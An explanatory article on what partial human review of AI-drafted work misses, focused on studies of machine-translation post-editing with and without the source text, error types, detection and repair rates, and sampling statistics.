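# What Partial Human Review of AI-Drafted Work Misses

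## Partial review and how its misses are counted

Partial review means checking a draft on some dimensions, or against some of the evidence, and accepting the rest unchecked. A dimension is one respect in which a draft can be good or bad, such as fluency, accuracy, completeness or security. Editors and auditors have always worked this way to some degree, and many people now handle AI-drafted work the same way. For example, a translator tidies a machine translation, a programmer accepts a code change from an AI agent, or a doctor signs a note written by an AI scribe (software that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note). Each of these drafts should be faithful to a source, such as the original text, the specification, the recorded visit or the patient's chart.

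The volume of AI-drafted work is a large part of the reason review is partial. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Institutions still rely on the person who signs the work. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a New York court rule under which a signature on an AI-assisted filing attests that a careful review took place. The signature does not record what the signer looked at. Its value depends on which errors the signer would have caught, and therefore on the residual errors, which are those still present after review.

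### Four ways of reviewing only part

Sometimes the reviewer has no source or cannot read it. The translation trade has separate terms for checking with and without the source. ISO's international standard *Translation services* (2015) defines "revision" as a bilingual examination of the translation against the original, and "review" as a monolingual examination of the translation alone. It requires revisers to have all the competences of a translator, and reviewers to be specialists in the subject. Outside the trade, people call both "review", which hides a big difference. A doctor who reads a note a week after the visit, without the recording and with a fading memory of the conversation, is in much the same position as a monolingual reviewer.

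An organisation can also assign review of some dimensions of the work and leave out others. A security engineer who checks a code change for vulnerabilities may not be responsible for checking whether it computes the right total. Williams points out that citation checking in law is a defined task with adequate software support. It is easy to assign and finish, but it doesn't establish whether the brief overlooks a precedent that decides the case.

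A review that was meant to be complete can also stop early. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, one of whom described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures the effect of stopping early, though with an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked figures taken from company financial statements and could look up only a fixed number of lines. It caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The experiment covers one model and offers no direct evidence about people.

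Finally, a reviewer may read only some of the items, sometimes a tiny fraction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of AI agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%. These forms of partial review can also be combined. A hospital that audits one note in fifty, and has the reviewer read it without the recording, is both sampling items and withholding the source.

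### Kinds of error

Someone who reads only the draft can see fluency errors, such as bad grammar or an odd phrase, but may have no way to see accuracy errors, where the draft's meaning doesn't match the source. Translation researchers usually make this distinction using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework in which expert annotators mark each faulty stretch of a translation and give it a category and a severity (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, *MQM Re-Annotation*, 2025). *Human Evaluation of English--Irish Transformer-Based NMT* (2024) lists additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text as the core accuracy categories, and punctuation, spelling, grammar, register and inconsistency as the core fluency categories.

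*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) counts terminology that is inappropriate for its context as a fluency error, but a wrong technical term can read smoothly and still change what a sentence means. A published count of fluency errors may therefore include some that nobody could detect without the source.

Accuracy errors divide further into commissions, which are wrong or invented content in the draft, and omissions, which are content the draft should include but doesn't.

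| Draft | Fluency error | Commission | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | "The patient should takes one tablet" | "Twice a day" becomes "three times a day" | The instruction "with food" is missing |
| Code | A misspelt variable name, used consistently | `<=` where the specification calls for `<` | No step subtracts refunds from the balance |
| Clinical note | A garbled sentence about sleep | A physical examination in the note of a telephone call | A penicillin allergy the patient mentioned is absent |

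Two of these come from studies. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the refund defect in a billing task. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the telephone examination failure in the output of commercial scribes. In one consultation, the clinician said aloud that an examination would normally be done at this point but was impossible by telephone, and the scribe still produced an examination section describing the patient's rash.

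Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot, even in principle, catch omissions, because nothing in a document points to what is absent, and that the only remedy is to redo the work. That seems right for a legal brief, where the relevant law has no fixed boundary, but it is too strong for a translation, where a patient reader can compare the text with the original and find the dropped clause. Code falls somewhere between the two. *Code Sophistication* (2022) finds that missing conditional paths, the branches a program needs for situations its author did not foresee, are hard to detect partly because the written code contains no local clue to them. Whether human reviewers miss omissions more often than errors of commission is unsettled. Although reviewers can query only what they can name, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI judges, cites a study in which physicians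 caught about a quarter to a third of each kind of error.

### Sampling items and sampling dimensions

Suppose a company holds 10,000 AI drafts. A reviewer draws 100 at random, checks each one fully against its source, and finds 5 flawed. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the US standards agency, gives the Wilson formula for the range of flaw rates compatible with such a result:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

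Here p̂ is the observed rate (0.05), n is the sample size (100), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives a range of 2.2% to 11.2%. After reading one draft in a hundred, the company can estimate that between about 220 and 1,120 of its drafts are flawed. A larger sample would narrow the range. For example, 20 flawed drafts in a sample of 400 would give 3.3% to 7.6%.

The interval is valid only if the sample is random and the reviewer catches every flawed draft in it. The sample is not random when AI monitors choose what people read, and the flaw rate among flagged items is little help in estimating the rate among unflagged ones. If the reviewer overlooks half of the flawed drafts, the interval describes only the flaws that this reviewer can see. Sampling also corrects almost none of the flaws, because most drafts go unread. At a 5% flaw rate, about 495 of the 9,900 unread drafts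 go out flawed.

Now suppose the company has someone read all 10,000 drafts for fluency alone. This could easily take more hours than the full check of 100, but the sample size for accuracy would be zero, so the share of drafts with a changed meaning could be anything. Reading another 10,000 the same way would make the fluency estimate more precise but add no information about accuracy. The company could estimate accuracy from fluency only by assuming that fluent drafts tend to be accurate, and justifying that assumption would require checking both on the same drafts.

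### How review changes the mix

Partial review also changes the composition of what remains. Take an invented batch with 100 errors, and assume that the reviewer fixes everything they catch and breaks nothing:

| Kind of error | Before review | Detection rate | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 60 | 90% | 6 |
| Accuracy: commission | 25 | 40% | 15 |
| Accuracy: omission | 15 | 30% | 10.5 |
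| All | 100 | 68.5% | 31.5 |

Before review, 40 of the 100 errors (40%) concerned meaning. After review, 25.5 of the remaining 31.5 did (81%). The counts after review include half errors because they are averages over many such batches.

Review reduced every kind of error here. But a manager who hears that it removed more than two thirds of all errors learns very little about errors of meaning, of which it removed 14.5 out of 40, or 36%. If the reviewer had caught 68.5% of every kind, the same number of errors would remain, but errors of meaning would still make up 40% of them. Readers of the finished text also lose a useful warning that a passage needs a second look, because review removed most of the bad grammar.

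### Three ways of counting misses

The detection rate is the share of known errors that a reviewer catches, so measuring it requires knowing what the errors are. The false alarm rate is the share of error-free items that the reviewer flags as wrong. A detection rate reported without a false alarm rate can mislead, because a reviewer who flags every item has a detection rate of 100%.

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI review systems over them; the best caught 71 and the worst 30. The main advantage of this method is an exact denominator, but planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Litvak states that the comparison with errors in real papers is unknown, and did not measure false positives.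 Software researchers have debated this problem for years. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) reports the objection that a planted fault is typically a single edit, while real faults often need fixes in several places. The choice of errors matters even within one experiment. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the planted defects, depending on the task.

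A planted-error session can also make errors unnaturally common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammography cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together. Radiologists missed the same cancers far more often in routine screening than in that session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes this as a persistent effect that also appears among airport security staff. An experiment in which half the drafts contain an error therefore probably overstates how well reviewers catch errors when they are rarer.

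Expert annotation doesn't require planting errors. Specialists compare real drafts with their sources, before and after review, and mark every error they see. The errors are natural, but the list's accuracy and completeness depend on the specialists. Riley and colleagues had professional translators recheck their own earlier MQM annotations. The translators deleted about a tenth of their marks and added new ones amounting to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. A single pass by experts therefore misses many errors, and if ordinary reviewers miss the same ones, their measured detection rate is too high.

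Annotators also need a standard for what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues tested how much the standard matters by having AI models judge candidate errors in clinical notes. With the model and the evidence fixed, replacing a strict instruction with a lenient one raised the share of candidates upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Human experts may well be more consistent than the models, but two studies could still report different error rates for the same notes.

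The remaining method is to look back at the work later. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022) describes software experts examining sampled projects together. In about 2.5 million lines of code, they identified 527 major, 1,683 moderate and 1,082 minor defects. This method finds real errors in real work, but a count of what remains gives no detection rate unless somebody also recorded what earlier review had removed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes keeping such records for AI research, noting when each defect was discovered and what review it had passed. Some defects surface long afterwards, and people disagree about what counts as one. Others may never surface. For example, an allergy missing from a patient's record comes to light only if somebody prescribes the drug. All three methods can undercount errors, and some researchers use formulas to estimate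 how many nobody found.

### Noticing and correcting

A reviewer who notices an error still has to fix it. Dissanayake and colleagues followed 71 instances in which a programmer received code with a planted defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. In 35 of them, the programmer produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a test with the wrong result. The programmer understood the evidence in 30 of those cases and successfully repaired the defect in 26 of the 30. Two more repairs came by other routes, for a total of 28. A study that counted only finished repairs would attribute the nine cases lost between evidence and repair to inattention.

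The same gap appears in translation, where reviewers also add errors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied the post-editing (correction by hand) of machine-translated abstracts about language technology. They compared experts in that field with a group of translators and linguists.

| Outcome | Field experts | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
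| Machine error corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Machine error changed, still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Machine error left untouched | 68 | 131 |
| New error introduced | 33 | 26 |

The experts changed 285 of the 353 machine errors, 30 of them incorrectly. A quarter of the errors in their finished texts were their own. Edits are only a rough measure of what an editor noticed, since an editor may see an awkward phrase and choose to leave it.

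A batch with N original errors ends up with N(1 − dc) + I errors, where d is the detection rate, c is the share of caught errors that the reviewer repairs properly, and I is the number of new errors. In the invented batch, a repair rate of 90% instead of 100% would raise the number of remaining errors from 31.5 to about 38. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-aid payments, also separates detection from repair. It starts by assuming an 80% chance that AI flags a detectable error and an 80% chance that a person then corrects it, so only 64% of detectable errors get fixed. Even perfect detection of those errors would leave the types that the AI cannot see uncorrected, according to the study.

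### Automation bias and scalable oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. In the older literature, Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, define an "omission error" as a person's failure to notice a problem that the machine did not flag, and a "commission error" as following bad advice from the machine. Both terms refer to the person's errors, which can cause confusion because studies of drafts usually use them for errors in the draft.

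A low detection rate does not by itself show automation bias. Even a suspicious reader who has only the English translation cannot tell that "three times a day" was "twice a day" in the original. The remedy also differs from the one for automation bias, because this reader needs the original text and a warning to be more careful would not help.

Scalable oversight is the search for methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues give two standard definitions: making good use of limited human oversight in training AI (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes one common idea, which is to split a hard task into parts that people can judge and then combine the judgments into a verdict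 on the whole. It is unclear whether this works for open-ended research tasks. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production, and they expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

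## Editing a machine translation without seeing the source

In monolingual post-editing, someone corrects a machine translation without the original text, or with an original they cannot read. This makes it an unusually clear case of partial review, because the editor has no way to check the draft against the source. Editors who can read the source may also skip that check, but for many different reasons.

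The idea is almost as old as machine translation. Koponen (2016), in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*, traces it to Edmundson and Hayes, who assumed in 1958 that an editor would work from the machine's output and a code for each word's grammatical role, without needing to see the original. One attraction was cost, because editors who need only one language should be cheaper to hire than translators. Some researchers were more interested in text that nobody would pay a translator for, such as forum posts. Others wanted to test the machine, reasoning that if a reader can work out the meaning from the draft alone, the machine must have preserved it.

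### Early results

In *Repairing Texts*, Krings and Koby challenge the idea that monolingual staff could make post-editing much cheaper. Hans Krings ran the experiments for a 1994 thesis, and Geoffrey Koby edited the English version. Kittredge's (2002) review, *Krings, Hans P. (2001): Repairing Texts*, describes post-editors correcting instructional texts in pencil on paper, many of them thinking aloud. Two systems of the period, SYSTRAN and METAL, had produced the drafts. Some experiments limited access to the source.

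Without the source, editors corrected 79% of the errors, according to Koponen's summary of the results. They corrected more than 90% of errors in word order and punctuation, but only 54% of those where the machine had chosen the wrong part of speech, such as a noun for a verb. The errors they left seriously altered the meaning of the sentences. Like the 68.5% in the invented batch above, the overall rate does not show how serious the remaining errors were. Krings did not consider editing without the source viable, even though it was slightly faster than editing with it.

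Koehn (2010) was more hopeful in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*. He gave ten Edinburgh students eight short news stories, four translated from Arabic and four from Chinese. The screen also showed the original, but none of the students could read either script, so they could pick up at most punctuation and a few numbers. Judges compared each edited sentence with a professional reference translation and accepted it only if it was fluent and had the same meaning in context.

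On average, the students got 35% of the Arabic sentences and 28% of the Chinese sentences right. Professional translations of the same stories scored only 61% and 66%, so the judges were strict. The best student reached 50% in both languages, and three students did about as well on the Arabic as the weakest professional, though with wide margins of error. Scores also varied by story. With only the draft to work from, students got 10% of sentences right in a report on a car explosion and 45% in two reports on politics.

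Koehn's measure has a drawback here because it counts a sentence as wrong whether its meaning is wrong or its English is merely clumsy. Some of the students' failures were just bad English, which they could have fixed without knowing any Chinese.

### Scoring language and meaning separately

Later experiments separated the two. Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien, in *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content*, recruited eight users of a support forum for Norton security software, four German speakers and four French speakers. They edited machine translations of English forum posts, some with the source and some without. One researcher for each language scored every segment before and after editing, on measures that included fluency and fidelity (how much of the source's content survived).

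In German, access to the source made little difference to fluency, which improved in 67.3% of segments without it and 70.2% with it. Fidelity improved in 43% of segments without the source and 56% with it, and worsened in 28% without it and 20% with it. In French, fidelity improved slightly more often without the source (67% against 64%). This was a small pilot, and the two conditions used different posts. One German editor, whose edits improved fidelity in only 13% of segments, dropped out before the tasks with the source, which may explain part of the German gap in fidelity.

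A follow-up with 13 volunteers gave clearer results, but only for translation from English to French. Germann, Mitchell and Roguet (2014), in *Data and report from user studies on monolingual post-editing*, had forum users score the edited posts from 1 to 4. The unedited draft averaged 3.09. The three editors without the source raised the average only to between 3.13 and 3.19, while the three with the source raised it to at least 3.51. From French to English, the two groups' scores overlapped, but two of the four editors without the source scored slightly below the unedited draft.

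Editing without the source can make a correct translation wrong, and data from Koponen and Salmi (2015), *On the correctness of machine translation*, can be used to calculate how often. They gave 48 translation students Finnish machine translations of two English newspaper articles to edit, then judged meaning and language separately. Of the 1,036 sentences that students edited, 763 had started with the wrong meaning and 273 with the right one. The students corrected the meaning of 303 of the 763 (40%) and made 60 of the 273 wrong (22%), so 49.8% of the edited sentences ended up with the right meaning. The students also marked 331 sentences as unintelligible, which at least warns the next person that something is wrong.

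The most direct comparison is Nitzke's *Monolingual post-editing* (2016). Twelve professional translators and twelve translation students worked on six short English texts. Each of them translated two into German from scratch, edited machine translations of two with the source, and edited machine translations of the other two without it. Nitzke then counted the surface (fluency) errors and content (accuracy) errors left in the finished texts.

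| Errors left per text | Edited without source | Edited with source | Translated from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface errors | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Content errors | 2.23 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

Texts edited without the source had about as few surface errors as texts edited with it, but more than seven times as many content errors. Content errors made up 63% of the remaining errors when the editor lacked the source, compared with 16% when the editor had it. Without the source, nearly all content errors (1.95 per text) were wrong information. In one text, a government that included a minister charged with crimes against humanity became a government invited to a ministerial meeting on human rights violations.

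The surface error counts probably make the editors who lacked the source look better than they were. These editors typed little more than a quarter as much as people translating from scratch, so they had fewer chances to make typing errors, and the software had no spell checker to catch such errors for either group. Nitzke counted errors only in the finished texts, so her figures don't show what share of the draft's errors the editors caught, and some of the content errors may come from editors misreading a poor draft.

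The professionals seem to have sensed the problem. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated their satisfaction at −0.68 for the texts they had edited without the source and 0.18 for those they had edited with it. Some participants tried to reconstruct the source by running the German draft back through Google Translate. This may have been more useful than usual because Google Translate had also produced the draft.

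### What an editor can repair from context

To repair an error without the source, an editor needs some sign that the draft is wrong and enough remaining information to work out what it should say. Koponen and Salmi give an easy example, a Finnish sentence about a "quite common" spider in which the adjective was wrongly plural, and 11 of 12 students corrected it. Editors can also recover the meaning of a sentence that has several errors. A sentence about workers who revolted over a ban on mobile phones contained five, including an untranslated English word, but all 12 students recovered the meaning because the story made sense in only one way.

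Sometimes the editor can see that something is wrong but cannot tell what belongs there. In Koehn's experiment, the machine rendered the name Johndroe as "Strong zhuo". No student could have recovered the original name from that, and some changed it to "Qiang Zhuo", which looks like an ordinary Chinese name. In the study by Mitchell and colleagues, a forum post contained the idiom "Thats what I was after", and the machine's German translation left out the verb. Three editors left the error in place. The fourth turned the translation into a sentence meaning "That's what I thought at least", which scored the maximum of 4 for fluency and 0 for fidelity. In both cases the unedited draft was better for the next reader because its error was obvious.

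Other errors give the editor no sign. One of Koponen and Salmi's articles reported that people make few extra calls "even when people are given unlimited cheap or free calls". In the Finnish, this became "even when people are called". Several students tried to fix the visibly broken end of the sentence, but none changed the part about being called, which fitted in well enough. In the other article, "decade and a half" became "quite a decade". Nine of eleven students edited that sentence, some by deleting the odd "quite a", but none guessed that five years were missing.

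Some errors of this kind are undetectable in principle. Suppose that 100 news reports contain the sentence "The committee approved the budget", that the machine has dropped a "not" in three of them, and that nothing else in the reports bears on the vote. An editor without the source has the same evidence in all 100 cases. Accepting every sentence catches none of the errors. Flagging every sentence catches all three but also queries all 97 correct sentences. Flagging a random half would, on average, catch half of the errors and query half of the correct sentences.

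Whether a reader can detect an error depends on the surrounding text and what the reader knows, not just on the type of error. If the next paragraph describes the committee's objections to the budget, the missing "not" becomes easy to spot. One of the professional translations in Koehn's comparison gave two days of rain in Mumbai as 243 centimetres instead of 243 millimetres. Almost two and a half metres of rain should make a reader suspicious, but a mistaken 234 millimetres would not. A missing clause leaves no sign if the sentence still reads as complete without it.

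### Whether domain knowledge can replace the source

The best results for monolingual post-editing came from an editor who knew the subject. In *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage* (Schwartz, 2014), one expert who knew no French edited the translation of a French scientific article, divided into 241 segments. The expert saw three machine translations of each segment and could combine them freely. The expert also recorded whether a bilingual editor should check each result.

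According to the paper's abstract, the expert successfully edited 86.7% of the sentences without asking for help. That figure is the share of segments the expert felt confident about, 209 of 241. A bilingual judge later rated 202 of those 209 as fully conveying the French. Of the other seven, four had minor faults, such as a poor choice of word, and two contained bad English that the expert could have caught. The last was perfectly fluent but had lost a clause.

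The result is impressive, and sending only the doubtful segments to a bilingual editor would have saved a lot of work here. It is weaker evidence that subject expertise can replace access to the source. Nobody without that expertise edited the same article, so the study cannot separate the effect of knowing the subject from that of having decent drafts. Schwartz also did not have the unedited translations judged for accuracy, so nobody knows how many errors of meaning the expert had to find. Having three drafts gave the expert a partial substitute for the source, because when one system drops a clause and another keeps it, the difference points to the error.

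The language pair may have helped as well. Schwartz reanalysed an earlier experiment in which eight people edited Russian-to-English translations without seeing the Russian. Some of the test documents had originally been in English, and professionals had translated them into Russian for the test. The editors got 71% of sentences right in those documents and 57% in documents originally written in Russian. A source whose phrasing is close to English seems easier to guess.

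Other studies give domain knowledge a smaller role. Koehn inferred its importance from differences between stories and did not measure what his students knew. Mitchell and colleagues recruited forum users who all used Norton products. Among the Germans, those who rated their English and product knowledge highest did best, but there was no such pattern among the French. One post described a computer problem in a long, badly punctuated sentence. The researchers judged its machine translation too garbled for any amount of domain knowledge to restore the meaning. Nitzke found no correlation between translation experience and the number of content errors.

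Expertise probably helps an editor mostly by making claims that would be surprising in the field easier to notice. A pharmacist would query a dose ten times too high, but would have no reason to question 20 mg where the source has 25 mg if both are normal doses of the drug. Expertise could even do harm when the source does contain something surprising, because the expert may "correct" it. In a mild example from Schwartz's study, the expert wrote "the data" where the French had *l'œuvre*, "the work", replacing the author's word with one more usual in a technical paper.

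### When the draft is fluent

Most of these experiments used a kind of machine translation that people have largely stopped using, and its bad grammar helped editors. Of the 120 raw sentences in Koponen and Salmi's material, 90 had the wrong meaning, and 87 of those also contained language errors. An editor who distrusted every ungrammatical sentence would have flagged nearly all the mistranslations, along with many sentences whose meaning was fine. A fluent system makes fewer errors of meaning, but bad grammar is less likely to alert editors to them. Editors could therefore catch a smaller share of the errors even as the number left after editing falls a long way.

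One result suggests that better drafts might make up for a missing source. In a second experiment by Germann and colleagues, judges compared 105 pairs of edited medical and humanitarian segments, preferring the version edited without the source in 45 cases and the version edited with it in 29. But the editors without the source had started from the output of an improved translation system, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better draft from the effect of losing the source.

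Picinini and Castilho (2025) tested more recent systems in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Four professional translators marked errors, without editing the text, in Brazilian Portuguese translations of travel reviews and eBay help pages. Microsoft's and DeepL's public systems had produced the translations in February 2024. The translators worked first from the Portuguese alone, and a week later with the English beside it. The researchers then classified all 333 reported errors and concluded that a reader could find 325 of them (98%) without the source.

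Some of these were errors of meaning that could be detected from context. Portuguese has different words for the wall of a room, a garden wall and a fortification, and one system used all three for the Great Wall of China. On a help page about buying "as a guest", the machine translation used the word for a hotel guest. The translators had whole documents, which makes such errors much easier to notice than in isolated sentences.

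The 98% is the share of errors that the researchers, who had the source, judged could be found without it, not the share that translators actually found. It also leaves out any error that no translator reported in either round, and the rechecking by Riley and colleagues suggests that professionals miss quite a few. The average totals with and without the source were similar, but individual translators varied widely. One marked 29 errors in a set of Microsoft translations without the source and 13 with it. Another marked 6 errors in a different set without the source and 17 with it. Even where the totals were similar, the errors marked may have differed between rounds, and some of those marked without the source may have been false alarms. The round without the source always came first, so the translators already knew the texts when they received the English.

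Reviewing without the source may be good enough for choosing between systems. The translators rated DeepL's output well above Microsoft's in both rounds, with average scores of 4.7 and 3.8 out of 5 without the source and 4.6 and 3.8 with it. But it isn't enough for approving a particular page, because six of the eight errors that required the source were major, compared with 44% of those visible without it. One translation turned a "steep" mountain ridge into an "incredible" one. An eBay page explained that people can usually buy cheaper items without an account, but the translation left out the next sentence, which said they need one to bid in an auction. A Portuguese reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

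## Editing a fluent machine translation with the source at hand

Post-editors normally have the original on the screen beside the draft and can read both. Nitzke's experiment showed how much this can help with errors of meaning. But editors don't have to look at the original, and the finished text rarely shows whether they did. An editor who reads only the draft and moves on because it makes sense has in effect done a monolingual review.

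### How much editors look at the source

In *Source or Target First?*, Volkart, Girletti and colleagues (2022) studied 20 translation students in Geneva. The students edited a news article of about 540 words, which DeepL had translated from English into French or Italian in 2020. Professors had marked 52 errors in the French translation and 42 in the Italian. For half of the article, the software showed each English segment first, and students had to click to see the translation. For the other half, it reversed the order.

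When the English came first, students spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each segment before opening the translation, about long enough to read it once. When the translation came first, they spent an average of 57.8 seconds before opening the English. Screen recordings show that by then most had started looking things up or editing, and some had finished the segment. Volkart and colleagues call this almost monolingual post-editing. They also cite earlier studies in which people looked at the source less when post-editing than when translating from scratch.

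Yet students corrected about the same share of errors with the English first (50.5%) as with the translation first (50.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.7 to 7.3 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. The study seems to count an error as corrected if the student edited it, so students may have put right fewer than half of the errors.

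One likely reason is that an editor can read the source before the draft without comparing the two. After four seconds with an English sentence, an editor probably remembers the gist, and a mistranslation that fits it will still look right. To notice that "twice a day" has become "three times a day", the editor has to compare the phrases. Students in both conditions could do that once they had clicked, but the order of the texts gave them no particular reason to.

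The researchers' error count could also hide a benefit. They did not separate errors of meaning from bad French or Italian, which reading the English does little to help students catch. If a third of the errors concerned meaning and students caught ten percentage points more of these when they read the English first, the overall rate would rise by only about three points, well within the confidence interval.

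Students made measurably more optional changes when they read the English first, about 51 per 1,000 words compared with 43 when they read the translation first. They seem to have become slightly more willing to depart from the draft without getting better at finding its errors.

Hearing the source while editing may be more useful. Volkart and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ciobanu and others in which revisers did better, especially on accuracy errors, when a synthetic voice read the source aloud as they revised. The editor still has to work out which passages to check closely, a problem that highlighted error spans are meant to solve.

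### Classifying edits

A single correction rate doesn't distinguish between the different things an editor can do. Bodart, Piette and Lefer (2024), in *The Machine Translation Post-Editing Annotation System (MTPEAS)*, describe a scheme that does. A teacher marks the errors in the machine translation before any student sees it. After the students edit it, the teacher compares each edited text with the draft and puts every change, and every marked error left uncorrected, into one of seven categories.

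| Passage in the draft | What the editor did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as an error | Put it right | Successful edit |
| Marked as an error | Improved it, but not enough | Incomplete edit |
| Marked as an error | Replaced it with something else wrong | Unsuccessful edit |
| Marked as an error | Left it alone | Missing edit |
| Not marked | Improved it | Value-adding edit |
| Not marked | Changed it to no effect | Unnecessary edit |
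| Not marked | Made it wrong | Error-introducing edit |

The scheme counts logical edits. If an editor replaces a French noun and then has to change the gender of its adjective, this counts as one edit.

Bodart and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 texts that Master's students had edited from English-to-French DeepL translations made in 2022. The students had already taken a course in post-editing and were asked to produce text of publishable quality, but they successfully corrected only about a fifth of the errors, with individual rates ranging from 4% to 38%. The 30 texts had 1,010 missing edits and 291 successful ones.

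The students may have left some errors uncorrected on purpose. Of the 99 errors marked in the two drafts, 42 concerned register and style, such as a clumsy phrase that followed the English too closely, and only eight concerned content. Bodart and colleagues conclude that the edited texts were worse overall than the raw machine translation, but by their own counts the students removed more errors (291) than they introduced (196).

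The two raters agreed on 82% of the passages to tag, and on the category for 76% of the passages they both tagged. When only one rater tagged a passage, the other had most often overlooked a missing edit (126 cases). An uncorrected error is easy to miss, even for a rater who has a list of the errors.

### A literal draft and an idiomatic one

Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, used this scheme to study how a draft's style affects the people who edit it. They had GPT-5.0 translate a 594-word British newspaper editorial about the future of the European Union into French twice. In the first prompt, they asked only for a translation. In the second, they asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, natural French expressions and no calques, which are phrases copied piece by piece from the English.

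The literal version translates "A paradigm shift is needed" as *Un changement de paradigme est nécessaire*. The idiomatic version has *Un véritable changement de cap s'impose*, roughly "a real change of course is essential". Two annotators with professional experience agreed on 31 errors in the literal version and 24 in the idiomatic one.

Twelve Master's students in translation, all native speakers of French with little training in post-editing, then each edited one version. The researchers assigned them at random, six to each version, and gave them 110 minutes for a full post-edit. The students could use the internet but not machine translation.

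On average, students left 49.2% of the errors untouched in the literal version and 70.8% in the idiomatic one. They successfully corrected 30.6% and 15.2%. (The second figure should be about 15.6%, because the published table miscalculates one student's rate.) The annotators' counts also give the averages per text:

| Average per text | Literal draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
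| Corrected successfully | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Changed, still wrong | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Left untouched | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| New errors introduced | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Errors in the finished text | 27.3 | 22.3 |

The counts for the three outcomes do not add up exactly to the number of errors in the draft because the annotators' tags did not match the original list one for one.

Students with the idiomatic draft were no worse at correcting the errors they changed, fixing 65% of them compared with 59% for students with the literal draft. The difference in results comes from the errors they left unchanged. Students with the idiomatic draft also made fewer changes of every kind, about 21 per text compared with 36.

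The texts edited from the idiomatic draft still ended up with fewer errors, because that draft had fewer to begin with and students added fewer. This doesn't necessarily make them better texts, since the annotators sometimes judged the errors in the idiomatic version to be more serious. Editing barely reduced the number of errors, as the average student fixed 3.8 and introduced 3.3. Students also improved about six error-free passages per text, whichever draft they edited.

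### How "European" went missing

One error shows why an idiomatic draft is hard to check. The editorial refers to the EU's response to a war "that has horrified European populations". The literal version has *a horrifié les populations européennes*, which matches the English word for word. The idiomatic version has *a profondément choqué les opinions publiques* ("deeply shocked public opinion"), which omits "European". Three of the six students who edited this version did not restore the word.

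A reader with only the French would have no reason to suspect an omission, because *les opinions publiques* is a complete and natural phrase. The students also had the English, but comparing the two was still harder than in the literal version, where an editor can match "European" to *européennes*. Almost every word has changed in the idiomatic version, so the editor has to decide whether "public opinion" is a fair rendering of "European populations". It mostly is, and the missing adjective can look like part of the rephrasing.

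Searching for the missing word would not have helped much either. The idiomatic version translates "the EU's response" as *la réponse européenne*, so an editor who quickly checks the translation for "European" will find it earlier in the same sentence. That phrase also suggests which public the author means, so some students may have noticed the omission and decided that the context was clear enough. The edited texts cannot show whether a student overlooked the omission or accepted it.

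Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the natural French led students to trust the draft too much. They also consider that comparing sentences with different structures takes more effort, and that students may have grown less alert because the idiomatic draft gave them less to do. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the second prompt changed both the vocabulary and the sentence structure.

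### Whether fluency hides errors or removes the easy ones

The study covers one editorial and one language pair, and with only six students per draft, a few careless ones could change the averages a lot. One student with the literal draft left 77% of the errors untouched, a higher share than that of four of the six students with the idiomatic draft. If the draft made no difference, randomly dividing the twelve students into two groups of six would separate them at least this clearly only about 4% of the time. The draft therefore probably made a difference, but the size of that difference is very uncertain.

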